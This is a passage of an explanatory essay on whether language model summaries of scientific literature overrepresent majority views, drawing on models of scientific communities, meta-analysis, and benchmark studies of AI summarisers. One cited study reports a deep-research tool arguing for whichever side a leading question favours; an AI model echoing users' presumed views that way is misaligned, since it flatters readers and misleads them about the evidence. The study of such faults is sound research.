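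The model is now weak support for the claim that scientists should talk less. But the premise is only that scientists should keep rival ideas under consideration for a time on hard problems, and Rosenstock and colleagues accept that. They list the need for a temporary spread of beliefs among the few results that hold in all the models they discuss. They are less sure how often real research is hard in the relevant sense, because nobody knows which fields resemble which simulations. Small effects and small samples are common in medicine and psychology, and the question of what binds electrons in high-temperature superconductors has stayed open for decades, but many everyday questions are probably much easier.

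In *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017), Pöyhönen simulated scientists who used different rules of thumb to explore possible research approaches. Mixing the rules helped only when the problem was hard enough. *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning* (2023) reports that differences in skill made simulated groups worse at simple tasks, while on complex tasks the effect depended on how densely the members were connected.

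### Larger communities and the risk of everyone being wrong

*Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) extended Zollman's 2010 model to communities of up to 96 scientists and varied size and density separately. Scientists chose between two methods that succeeded 50% and 49% of the time. After 2,000 rounds, the sparsest networks did best only in communities of eight or fewer. In communities of 12 or more, the best density was intermediate, at about 35% of all possible contacts. After 10,000 rounds, the best density for the larger communities fell to about 20%, since sparse networks can benefit from extra time.

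Very sparse networks fail too, because scientists keep exploring but the good method doesn't spread. In a community of 48, an average of roughly 80% of scientists favoured the better method after 2,000 rounds, whether the network had 4% of the possible links or 78%. In most runs of the sparse network, about four-fifths of the scientists were right and the rest were still working on the other method. In the dense network, the whole community was right in about three runs out of four and wrong in the rest.

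The dense network's average result hides the risk of a bad run, in which every scientist agrees on the worse method. A scientist who joins the field during such a run finds nobody whose results could change her mind, and from inside the field she can't tell that run from a good one. In the sparse network, she could find somebody on either side of the question.

As a compromise, Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 scientists into tightly connected groups, with a few links between them, and gradually replaced links within groups by random ones. Each group learns quickly and may well settle on the wrong method. But different groups settle on different methods, and the links between them let one group correct another. Jonard and colleagues conclude that semi-isolated groups help a community balance variety against the spread of good results, though they add that nobody yet fully understands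 when less communication helps. The design looks much like ordinary science, with its laboratories and schools of thought, which may be one reason complete false convergence is rare in the historical record.

### Tests on people

Experiments with human volunteers have given mixed results. In most of them, people search for good solutions to a puzzle and can copy one another's, which is a different task from the bandit model. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), simulations by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had suggested that less connected groups would do better on complex problems. But when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested this on people, groups whose members were only a few steps apart in the network earned more, even when the problem was complex.

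Other experiments give the idea more support. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mason and two colleagues in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer found that groups who communicated occasionally could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks gave people time to explore on their own. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) still describes the research on which networks solve complex problems best as contradictory.

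These experiments used short puzzles, a few volunteers and a clear score. Scientists work for years, argue about what counts as success and can read the reasons behind a colleague's result as well as the result. The experiments are enough to rule out a general law that less communication is better. They provide little evidence on whether a field should keep pursuing a weaker theory, because none tested that directly.

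### Other ways to keep a rival idea alive

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways to improve a group's solutions work by widening the range of solutions people try or by slowing the spread of any one solution. Limiting communication is one of these ways, but it is not very attractive, because scientists want to share their work, other people need it, and a community that misjudged how hard its problem was would lose time for nothing.

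Some behaviours that would usually be considered faults can also keep a community from settling too early. In a bandit model by Gabriel and O'Connor, scientists were more likely to accept evidence that fitted what they already believed. A mild form of this bias made the community more accurate, because people stuck with unpopular methods for longer, but a strong form split it into camps that never agreed. Fazelpour and Steel found that moderate distrust between two groups of scientists could also help. Jingyi Wu modelled a community in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised one. The dominant group learns less and so keeps testing a wider range of methods, while the marginalised group sees everybody's results and reaches the truth more often, though in real life it may get little credit. Wu's model also fits companies that read academic research but keep their own results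 secret, and in that case the companies benefit from the variety.

A more appealing option is for scientists to test the less promising method on purpose. Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated scientists who usually chose the method with the better record but occasionally tried the other one. The ring still did better than the complete network when they did this rarely, but the complete network did better when they did it often, because the extra testing kept producing evidence about the rival method and everyone saw the results. The scientists could all believe that one method was better, as Kitcher's chemists did, and still keep testing the other.

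Testing a method you think is worse takes your time, while everybody gains from what you find, so individual scientists will do too little of it. Funding agencies can help, and philosophers who have compared the possible remedies tend to favour this one. An agency can give most of its money to the leading approach and keep a smaller amount for others. When reviewers disagree about which ideas are promising, it can reject the clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. In fields with expensive equipment, where a laboratory can't easily change direction, it can give long grants to the few groups that work on the unpopular approach. Those groups take a larger risk with their careers, so fairness may require compensating them. But it would be unethical for doctors to assign patients to a treatment they are confident is worse, however much the field might learn from it.

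*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) illustrates how much the division of effort can matter. A prize lies in one of 16 boxes. Eight searchers each get a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and each may open one box. If they all follow their own clues, somebody finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the box named most often, they succeed 38% of the time. If a coordinator instead uses the pooled clues to send them to the eight likeliest boxes, they succeed 86% of the time. Even opening eight different boxes without any clues would succeed 50% of the time.

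This model covers a single search, not a field that learns over the years, and pooling clues does harm only when the clues are poor. With plentiful evidence, the most popular box is almost always right. But the model separates how much people know from whether they all act on it in the same way, which the ring and the complete network mix together. Nakajima's searchers do best when they share everything and then open different boxes. If they share everything and compete, splitting the prize between those who find it, they succeed only about 60% of the time. That is well above their success rate when everyone opens the same box, but below their rate when they follow their own clues. Kitcher's ambitious chemists did almost as well as the best possible split, so how far competition can replace coordination seems to depend on the details.

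Scientists sometimes choose to work in isolation from one another. The Event Horizon Telescope team, whose network of radio telescopes produced the first image of a black hole, had four groups build images separately, with different methods, and compare them only at the end. All four were working on the same question, so the isolation guarded against shared mistakes more than it preserved rival theories. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) considers how to organise the project's successor. It discusses the modelling results on sparse communities and treats transient diversity as something a collaboration can plan for.

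All of these measures can also last too long. In the models, communities that are too stubborn, too distrustful or too isolated stay divided forever, and some of their members keep using the worse method. Outsiders may want a real field to stay divided. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos partly to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease, and the longer scientists appeared to disagree, the longer the companies could put off regulation.

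## What it means for a summary to favour the majority

Models of scientific communities give some support to keeping rival ideas under consideration on hard problems, so it matters whether summaries push those ideas out. The second premise of the worry is that language model summaries give the majority view more than its share. Testing this requires deciding what the majority's share is and distinguishing this fault from others that can look like it.

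Suppose a summariser gathers 20 equally good papers on what binds the electrons in copper-based superconductors. Thirteen favour magnetic fluctuations and seven favour crystal vibrations. The summariser could describe this split in several ways.

| Kind of summary | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "In copper-based materials, about two-thirds of papers favour magnetic fluctuations and a third favour crystal vibrations." |
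| Majority-favouring | "Magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons in copper-based materials, though a few papers disagree." |
| False balance | "Researchers are evenly split between the two explanations." |
| Overgeneralisation | "About two-thirds of papers attribute high-temperature superconductivity to magnetic fluctuations." |
| One-sidedness | Asked why crystal vibrations bind the electrons, the tool presents the seven papers that support this and omits the rest. |

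In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) attribute majority-favouring summaries to how models combine their sources, not to missing information. But missing information can have the same effect. If the field is split 13 to 7 and the tool's search returns 16 papers on one side and 4 on the other, a summary can reflect the retrieved papers exactly and still mislead the physicist about her field. A tester who gives the model a fixed set of documents will not catch this problem.

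Overgeneralisation means making a claim broader than the study supports. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch describes three forms of it that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for. A summary can drop a number, so that "23% of participants" becomes "people". It can turn a past result into a general truth, so that "participants reported lower anxiety" becomes "the intervention reduces anxiety". Or it can turn a finding into advice. Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee mostly compared summaries with abstracts, which are unusually cautious, and that scientists routinely generalise further in their own discussion sections. The objection is fair for a summary of one paper, but dropping a study's limits can do more damage in a summary of many. If magnetic fluctuations explain one family of materials and vibrations explain another, a summary that leaves out the families makes two compatible findings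 look contradictory, and the explanation with more papers appears to be the correct one.

How one-sided a summary is depends on how the question is worded. When the McGill Office for Science and Society asked Consensus about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin, the answer was favourable. When it asked for the "scientific consensus", the tool used different papers and reported that there was too little high-quality evidence. A leading question can tilt a summary towards the majority or the minority, so a test of the second premise needs neutral questions or a set of questions that lean each way.

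### A formula for the tilt

A simple formula can represent how far a summary leans. If a view has share $s$ in the sources, suppose the summary gives it the share

$$\frac{s^g}{s^g + (1-s)^g}.$$

With $g = 1$ the summary is faithful, so a view with a share of 0.65 keeps that share. With $g = 2$ the share rises to 0.78, and with $g = 0$ it becomes 0.5, whatever the sources contain. A tilt above 1 resembles what researchers on cultural change call conformity. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) describes conformity as copying the numerical majority. The formula is only an illustration, since a real summariser might exaggerate narrow majorities and play down large ones.

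The formula extends to more than two views if the summariser raises every share to the same power $g$ and then rescales. A divided minority then loses far more than a united one of the same size. In the example of the physicist and her student, a report made a six-to-four split look closer to nine to one. With only two explanations, that would take a $g$ of about 5.4. If the minority instead consists of four rivals with a tenth of the papers each, $g = 2$ is enough to give magnetic fluctuations 90% of the summary and each rival 2.5%.

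Suppose that scientists write their next papers in the proportions they found in the summary, and the tool then summarises those papers. With $g = 2$, the majority's share goes from 0.65 to 0.78, then 0.92, then 0.99. Even a tilt of 1.1 eventually leaves only the more common view, though the share takes about 21 rounds to reach 0.99. These figures assume that every scientist follows the summary, that new experiments change nobody's mind, and that each round of papers completely replaces the last. If only a tenth of the literature were replaced in each round, the first step with $g = 2$ would take the share from 0.65 to about 0.66. Researchers have built fuller models of this feedback.

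Estimating $g$ for a real summary requires measuring the shares in it. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) had models cite their sources after each sentence and counted how many of the cited documents took each side. They compared the result with an even split, which they call fairness, and with the split in the source documents, which they call faithfulness. In one of their two collections, the average split in the sources was 0.65 to 0.35. They treat the even split as more important because they chose questions on which they regard both sides as equally valid, such as whether law school is worth it, and excluded questions like whether the earth is flat.

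A count of citations can miss how well a summary describes each view. A summary could give crystal vibrations a third of its citations but describe the theory so vaguely that no supporter would recognise it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) scores how well a summary represents each opinion and defines "minority bias" as the gap between the average score of minority opinions and the average score of the others.

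### False balance

False balance gives a weakly supported view more space than its evidence warrants. Critics of journalism used the term for news reports that set one climate scientist against one person who denies that humans are warming the planet. About 97% of scientific papers on the question support human-caused warming, according to *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016). An even split is reasonable for law school but would be badly wrong for climate change.

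False balance and majority-favouring usually distort a summary in opposite directions, but a summary can have both faults at once, because false balance departs from the evidence and majority-favouring departs from the sources. If most papers on a treatment are favourable but weak, a summary that calls the treatment proven exaggerates the majority view and also gives a poorly supported view more weight than it deserves.

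Journalists have tried to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and adding where most experts stand. Koehler tested whether that is enough. Participants saw a table with the number of experts on each side of an issue, using real panels of film critics and economists. Some also read one comment from each side, and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments. Compared with participants who saw only the table, they perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between strong and weak consensus in their ratings. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy.

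In a more encouraging later experiment, Megan Imundo and a colleague found that people gave less weight to climate change deniers when the text emphasised the expert consensus, according to Northwestern University (2022). This is compatible with Koehler's result, since stating the consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it. Neither experiment tested scientists reading about their own field, who may be harder to mislead. But Koehler's result means that correct numbers don't guarantee a correct impression. A summary could state the 13-to-7 split accurately, give each theory one lively paragraph, and leave a newcomer thinking that the field is evenly divided.

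### When a majority is good evidence

Suppose eleven teams independently study a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such teams, it will be right about 98% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, following a majority is sensible when each member does better than chance and the members decide independently. If each of the eleven teams is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time but all rely on the same instrument, so that they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single team. If the teams instead took their assumptions from the same summary, the majority would be right somewhere between 60% and 75% of the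 time.

When the conditions hold, a reader should be more confident in the majority view than its share suggests. Suppose eight of the eleven teams (73%) answer yes and three answer no. Three of the yes answers cancel the three no answers, and each of the other five multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the odds are now about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. A summary can therefore correctly put the probability of yes at 88%, or state that the evidence strongly favours yes. It would be an easy mistake to write instead that 88% of the teams, or nearly all of them, answered yes.

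### Why "most studies find nothing" can mislead

Counting studies is much less reliable when the studies are small. Suppose 20 teams test whether a drug has any effect. If the drug works, each team has a 30% chance of detecting the effect, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Seven teams report an effect and thirteen don't. "Most studies find nothing" accurately describes these results, but many readers would conclude from it that the drug doesn't work.

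They would almost certainly be wrong. A positive result is six times as likely if the drug works (0.30 against 0.05), while a negative one is only slightly less likely if it works (0.70 against 0.95). Taken together, the results favour a real effect by

$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.05}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{13} \approx 5{,}300 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the drug did nothing, 20 studies would produce one false positive on average, and they would produce seven or more only about once in 30,000 sets of 20. With only three positive studies out of 20, the evidence would be roughly balanced between the drug working and not working.

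This calculation assumes that every study was published. Each unpublished study that found no effect weakens the case a little, and 28 of them would cancel it. That is a lot for a field with 20 published studies, but it is possible if journals in the field reject null results.

A 30% chance of detecting a real effect is realistic. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* found that in trials for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, the median chance of detecting the effect that the pooled trials indicated was 23%. *The Impact of Study Size on Meta-analyses* found that in 70% of the pooled analyses in Cochrane reviews, every study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in risk.

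Reviewers call this kind of tally vote counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it unacceptable when the votes depend on statistical significance (whether a result would be unlikely if there were no effect). Adding studies can make it worse. In the drug example, most results would be positive about 16% of the time with five studies but 2% of the time with 20, because the share of positive studies settles near 30%. McKenzie and Brennan accept a count of which way each result points, significant or not, when better data are missing. They also warn that phrases such as "most studies found" often amount to vote counting by an undisclosed rule. A summariser can easily produce such phrases.

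The better method is meta-analysis, which averages the size of the effect across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i \theta_i / v_i}{\sum_i 1/v_i},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the effect that study $i$ measured and $v_i$ is the variance of that measurement, which is usually smaller in larger studies. Suppose four trials each find that a drug lowers a pain score by 4 points, with a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 2.5. An effect normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so none of the four does, and the vote is 4 to 0 against the drug. The pooled estimate is still 4 points, but its standard error is 1.25, so the effect is clearly significant.

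Cochrane warns that meta-analysis does not guarantee a valid result. *Targeting Next Generations to Change the Common Practice of Underpowered Research* points out that pooling can make an estimate less accurate if studies without significant results tend to go unpublished. An average can also hide disagreement. If a treatment helps half the patients and harms the other half, the average effect may be zero, and a summary that reported only the average would describe neither group accurately.

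### How Consensus counts papers

Consensus openly counts votes in its coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, which Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips* (2026) still described in July 2026. The meter gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and the librarian Aaron Tay lists other faults in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (2025). The meter counts a tiny effect as much as a large one and combines papers that asked slightly different questions. The labels on the bar are also the model's own judgements of what each paper found.

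Tay (2025), in *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*, gives the example of whether chess training improves children's performance at school. The meter classed seven papers as "yes", two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no". None of the seven "yes" papers, the largest group, was a randomised trial, a systematic review or a meta-analysis, and the papers of those kinds were among the more negative ones. Tay concludes that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect. The meter's details included the information behind this conclusion, but someone who only glanced at the bar would come away with the opposite impression.

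The choice of papers matters as well as the count. Consensus ranks about 1,500 search results by how well they match the question and by signs of quality such as citations, recency and the journal's reputation, then summarises only the top papers. Tay notes that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the later ones that refute them, so a ranking that rewards citations could favour an outdated majority.

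A tool can also switch between counting studies and weighing them without any indication to the reader. The McGill Office asked Consensus the same question about acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy three times. The first and third answers attributed the finding of no increased risk of low birth weight to "some studies". The second attributed it to "large studies and systematic reviews", which is a much stronger reason to believe it.

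### Papers, experts or strength of evidence

A summary could give each view its share of papers, its share of experts, or a weight that matches its evidence. On climate change the choice makes little difference, because most papers, most experts and the evidence all support human-caused warming. *Consensus Handbook* (2024) reports that Naomi Oreskes examined 928 papers on the subject in 2004 and found none that rejected it. Later researchers surveyed scientists directly, and Koehler reports about 97% agreement among both papers and experts.

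In other cases the three can differ. The share of papers on each side depends on who writes papers. The McGill Office found Consensus generous to ear acupuncture and other doubtful therapies, and attributes this partly to their critics publishing mostly in blogs, magazines and podcasts, which the tool does not search. One productive laboratory can also publish more than ten slow ones. Counting experts avoids both problems, but someone has to decide who is an expert, and if only practising acupuncturists qualify, the result will be no better.

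Strength of evidence is the best guide to what is true, and researchers have established ways to measure it in drug trials. But superconductor research has no single effect to average, and physicists disagree about how much each kind of experiment should count. A summariser that weighed the evidence would have to take a side in that disagreement. If many physicists used the same tool, they would all get summaries that took the same side, so a count of papers might be safer to report, as long as readers knew that it did not measure the strength of the evidence.

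The physicist with one student to assign needs both kinds of information because, in Kitcher's model, a scientist's choice depends on how promising each method is and how crowded it already is. The strength of the evidence helps her judge a method's promise, and the share of papers or experts helps her judge how crowded it is. "Most researchers favour magnetic fluctuations" is information about crowding, but she could easily mistake it for a verdict on the evidence.

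The second premise must therefore be that summaries give the more common view a larger share than it has in the sources, and that the evidence does not justify the difference. A summary that turned a 97% majority on climate change into 99.9% would favour the majority but do almost no harm. The same tilt of $g = 2$ on an open question with a 65% majority would cut the minority's share from 35% to 22%, and according to the models, open questions are the ones on which a community has reason to keep its rival ideas.

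## How language models summarise contested findings

Researchers have run several large tests of language model summaries, but few directly test whether the summaries overrepresent the majority view. The clearest report of this comes from summaries of public opinion. Tests on scientific texts have mostly measured other faults, such as claims broader than the study behind them, statements that contradict expert reviews, and reliance on whichever source comes first. Some of these faults could tilt a summary towards the majority view under particular conditions, and one would probably tilt it away.

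### Claims broader than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts, which were 200 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it took one of the three forms described earlier, such as a past result put in the present tense. Across all the abstracts, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for a model's summary as for the abstract itself.

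The newer models differed widely in how often their summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts contained one themselves. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion, first when the models were only asked to summarise and then when they were also instructed not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
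|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

When asked for accuracy, LLaMA added a broad conclusion to 73 of the 80 abstracts that lacked one. Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

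In a second comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles that specialists had summarised for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same articles. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in frequency is smaller. If 30% of the specialists' summaries contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

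It is less clear that a broad conclusion is a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether any of the broad claims, by people or by models, went beyond the evidence, and they coded 54% of the 200 abstracts as already containing one. In one of their examples, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", which few doctors would call a distortion. Other changes matter more. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two particular weekly doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

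Grawitch's objection that abstracts are unusually cautious does not apply to the comparison with Journal Watch, because both sets of summaries were based on full articles. The comparison does not show whether the specialists' or the models' summaries were closer to what the evidence supported. Specialists writing for doctors may also be more careful than, for example, university press officers.

Even if every broad conclusion were a mistake, overgeneralising would not by itself favour the majority view. If a model leaves out the limits on the findings of all 20 papers on copper-based superconductors, the papers still split 13 to 7 between the two explanations. The models are also several generations old, as the newest came out in early 2025.

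### Errors measured against systematic reviews

More recent models still draw overly broad conclusions, according to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Jung's article on AI tools and Cochrane reviews. By October 2026, the team had collected 9,214 questions. They tested the tools on 268, all from reviews published after the main models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

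To score an answer, the team split it into single factual statements and compared each with the Cochrane review. Suppose an answer contains $n$ statements, of which the review supports $s$ and contradicts $c$. Its precision $P$ and overall score $F_1$ are

$$P = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $R$ is the share of the reviewers' own conclusions that the answer covers. An answer with ten statements, six supported and one contradicted, which covers half of what the reviewers concluded, has a precision of 0.54 and a score of about 0.52. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, averaged 0.52 even though it could look up the Cochrane reviews while answering. With the reviews blocked, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411, compared with o3-deep-research's 0.337.

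A low score can come from leaving things out, or from adding true statements that the review does not contain, so contradictions are a better sign of error. Google's AI Overview contradicted the review at least once in 56.3% of its answers, Google's AI Mode in 59% and OpenEvidence in 50.8%. These figures depend partly on the length of the answers. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of contradicting the review, an answer with 15 statements would contain at least one contradiction 54% of the time. Contradictions are also hard to judge. Two doctors who labelled the same statements as supported, unsupported or contradicted agreed on 69% of them.

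Jung and colleagues closely read 20 of the tools' working logs. In 18, the tool had mishandled the evidence it found, for instance by overstating the certainty of very uncertain results or by giving effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources. Poor searching or source selection contributed to the errors in only six. Better access to papers would therefore not fix most of these errors.

The test measures error but gives little evidence about whether tools favour majority views. A tool that reports a harmful treatment as helpful might be repeating either the more common view or the less common one, and the scoring treats both the same. The test also lacks a human benchmark, because no second group of experts answered the questions independently. The team submitted each review's own conclusion as if it were an answer, which scored 0.95, but that only shows how high scores can go.

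Two other studies do compare models with people, and the models perform better. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, built a tool called PaperQA2 whose summaries of scientific topics were significantly more accurate than the existing Wikipedia articles. They also had it check 93 biology papers for claims that other papers contradicted. It found 2.34 per paper on average, and experts confirmed 70% of them. So a language model can find disagreement in a literature when asked to, but this doesn't show that it would mention the disagreement unprompted in a summary.

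The second study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), covers papers on whether microbes cause cancer. It reports that the answers of different models overlapped with one another about as much as the experts' answers did, except on the papers' limitations. The models tended to name the same limitations, while each expert usually raised different ones, so the experts together identified a wider range. Researchers in a field may therefore encounter more kinds of doubt about a paper when several experts read it than when several models do.

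### Answers that follow the question

For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep research tools in August 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Such questions can lean heavily one way, like "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The team called an answer one-sided if it contained no statement supporting one of the two sides.

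GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the debate questions, the lowest rate among the deep research tools, and Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode had the highest, at 94.8%. The one-sided answers did not usually sound certain. Fewer than 20% of any deep research tool's answers were both one-sided and strongly confident, and none of Copilot's were. By contrast, Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions and used very confident wording in more than 90%.

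When the team asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same controversy from opposite directions, it argued for whichever side the question favoured. A summariser with this fault gives users back the view they started with. The physicist who suspects that crystal vibrations matter could ask why vibrations bind the electrons and receive several pages of support. Her colleague could ask the same about magnetic fluctuations and receive similar support. They would learn little about each other's side, but neither would be likely to give up her project. This fault therefore seems more likely to produce lasting camps, as in Gabriel and O'Connor's model, than false convergence.

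The test would also have missed many summaries that favour the majority view, because it does not count an answer as one-sided if it has nineteen statements for one side and one for the other. The team did not score the remaining 135 questions for balance. Those questions came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine, so the figures describe public controversies and not scientific ones.

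### Sources that disagree

A model asked a neutral question may still give an unbalanced answer. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) took 100 contested questions from a collection that includes whether infinite scrolling is good web design. For each question, they gave three small models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B) web pages that disagreed and asked for a three-paragraph report on the topic. They then split each report into single claims and checked every claim against every page.

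Between 51% and 54% of the claims, depending on the model, had at least one page in favour and at least one against. Asking the models to hedge, attribute statements to their sources and point out conflicts hardly changed the share. With the most detailed instructions, it fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3. The scoring may be part of the problem, because a report that states "one group found an increase, and another found none" is balanced but can count as two claims that each take a side. Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive.

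For each claim, the team also calculated what fraction of the pages that took a position were against it. The average over all claims was between 0.14 and 0.19, with undisputed claims counted as zero. Since just over half of the claims were contested, on average at most about a third of the pages that took a position on a contested claim were against it. The models' contested claims therefore tended to side with the larger group of pages. This fits a pull towards the majority, but the same numbers could arise if the reports consisted mostly of uncontroversial details that a stray page happened to dispute. The figures also do not show how much space the reports gave to the smaller group.

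One of the team's examples shows more clearly a model being swayed by the number of sources. In a separate multiple-choice test, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. When the team told it that its sources conflicted and asked it to answer again, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking but misleading pages stated that chewing gum was illegal.

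The order of the sources also matters. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting texts. For about half the sets, the models had to write a summary that did justice to all the texts. The team estimated each text's contribution by removing texts in different combinations and measuring how much this lowered the summary's probability under a separate small language model. They converted the contributions into a score from 0 (all texts contributed equally) to 100 (only one contributed). On sets of differing political and social viewpoints, GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31.0. The score agreed with human judgements of balance about as well as two human judges agreed with each other.

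In all seven models, the first text contributed more than an equal share. When Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, summarised differing viewpoints, the first text contributed 35% of the total, compared with about 22% if the four or five texts in a typical set had contributed equally. After the texts were shuffled, whichever came first still had the advantage. A simple classifier could usually tell from the model's internal activations whether the texts disagreed, so the model did not fail for lack of information about the conflict.

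This bias depends on a paper's position in the list, so it favours the majority view only if majority papers tend to come first. Suppose a summary of the 20 superconductor papers takes 35% of its content from the first paper and divides the rest equally among the other 19. If the first paper favours magnetic fluctuations, that view gets about 76% of the summary instead of 65%. If the first paper favours crystal vibrations, magnetic fluctuations get only about 44%. With the papers in random order, the share for magnetic fluctuations would average 65% over many readers. But a tool that ranks papers partly by citations, as Consensus does, may put a well-known majority paper first every time, and then every reader would see a summary that gives magnetic fluctuations 76%.

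The test closest to real scientific disputes comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*. They wrote 3,602 questions, such as how one hormone affects another, and paired each with two to four abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Two reviewers checked whether each set of abstracts agreed, really conflicted, or only seemed to conflict because the studies used different conditions. The reviewers gave the same verdict about 88% of the time, and the team kept only questions that both approved.

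Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, underestimated the disagreement. On average they recognised 50.6% of the real conflicts and attributed another 34.9% to differences in study conditions. A summary with this fault would make a field look more settled than it is. Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar overstatement of agreement in summaries of the Spanish plume papers.

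When the models had to answer the questions, they erred in the other direction. For real conflicts, the team wanted one best-supported conclusion, with the opposing findings listed as limitations. Even when the instructions explained this and named the type of conflict, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion in only 4% to 34% of cases. In 69% of the failures, they did not commit to a main conclusion. Asked about a gene variant and the risk of bowel cancer, for example, one of the Qwen models only listed the opposing studies. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant reduced the risk, because one abstract described a meta-analysis that found this.

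Whether such hedging is a fault depends on the reader. A doctor needs to know that a randomised trial outweighs a preliminary study, and a summary that lists the two side by side gives a false balance. A scientist choosing a project may be better off with the list, since it keeps both ideas in view. The more capable models took a side more often, but not always the side the reviewers had taken. In 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures, the abstracts supported its conclusion but the reviewers preferred another. Zhang and colleagues accept that some of these conflicts allow more than one reasonable reading. They ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with very little, so tools that reason at length might do better.

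In any case, the design could not have revealed a tendency to favour the majority view. To find disputes, the team searched a database for pairs such as a drug and a disease, then took two papers listed as reporting a positive relation and two listed as reporting a negative one. Most sets were therefore close to evenly split, with no majority to favour.

### A pull towards the expected answer

A model also brings expectations from its training text to the papers it summarises. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) uses a puzzle to test whether these expectations can outweigh the evidence the model is given. In the puzzle, twelve laboratories had repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying error had reversed every result in some laboratories' records, turning increases into decreases and vice versa. The model had to work out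 which records the error had affected. If two laboratories' records showed the same direction for a shared experiment, the error had reversed both or neither, and if they showed opposite directions, it had reversed exactly one.

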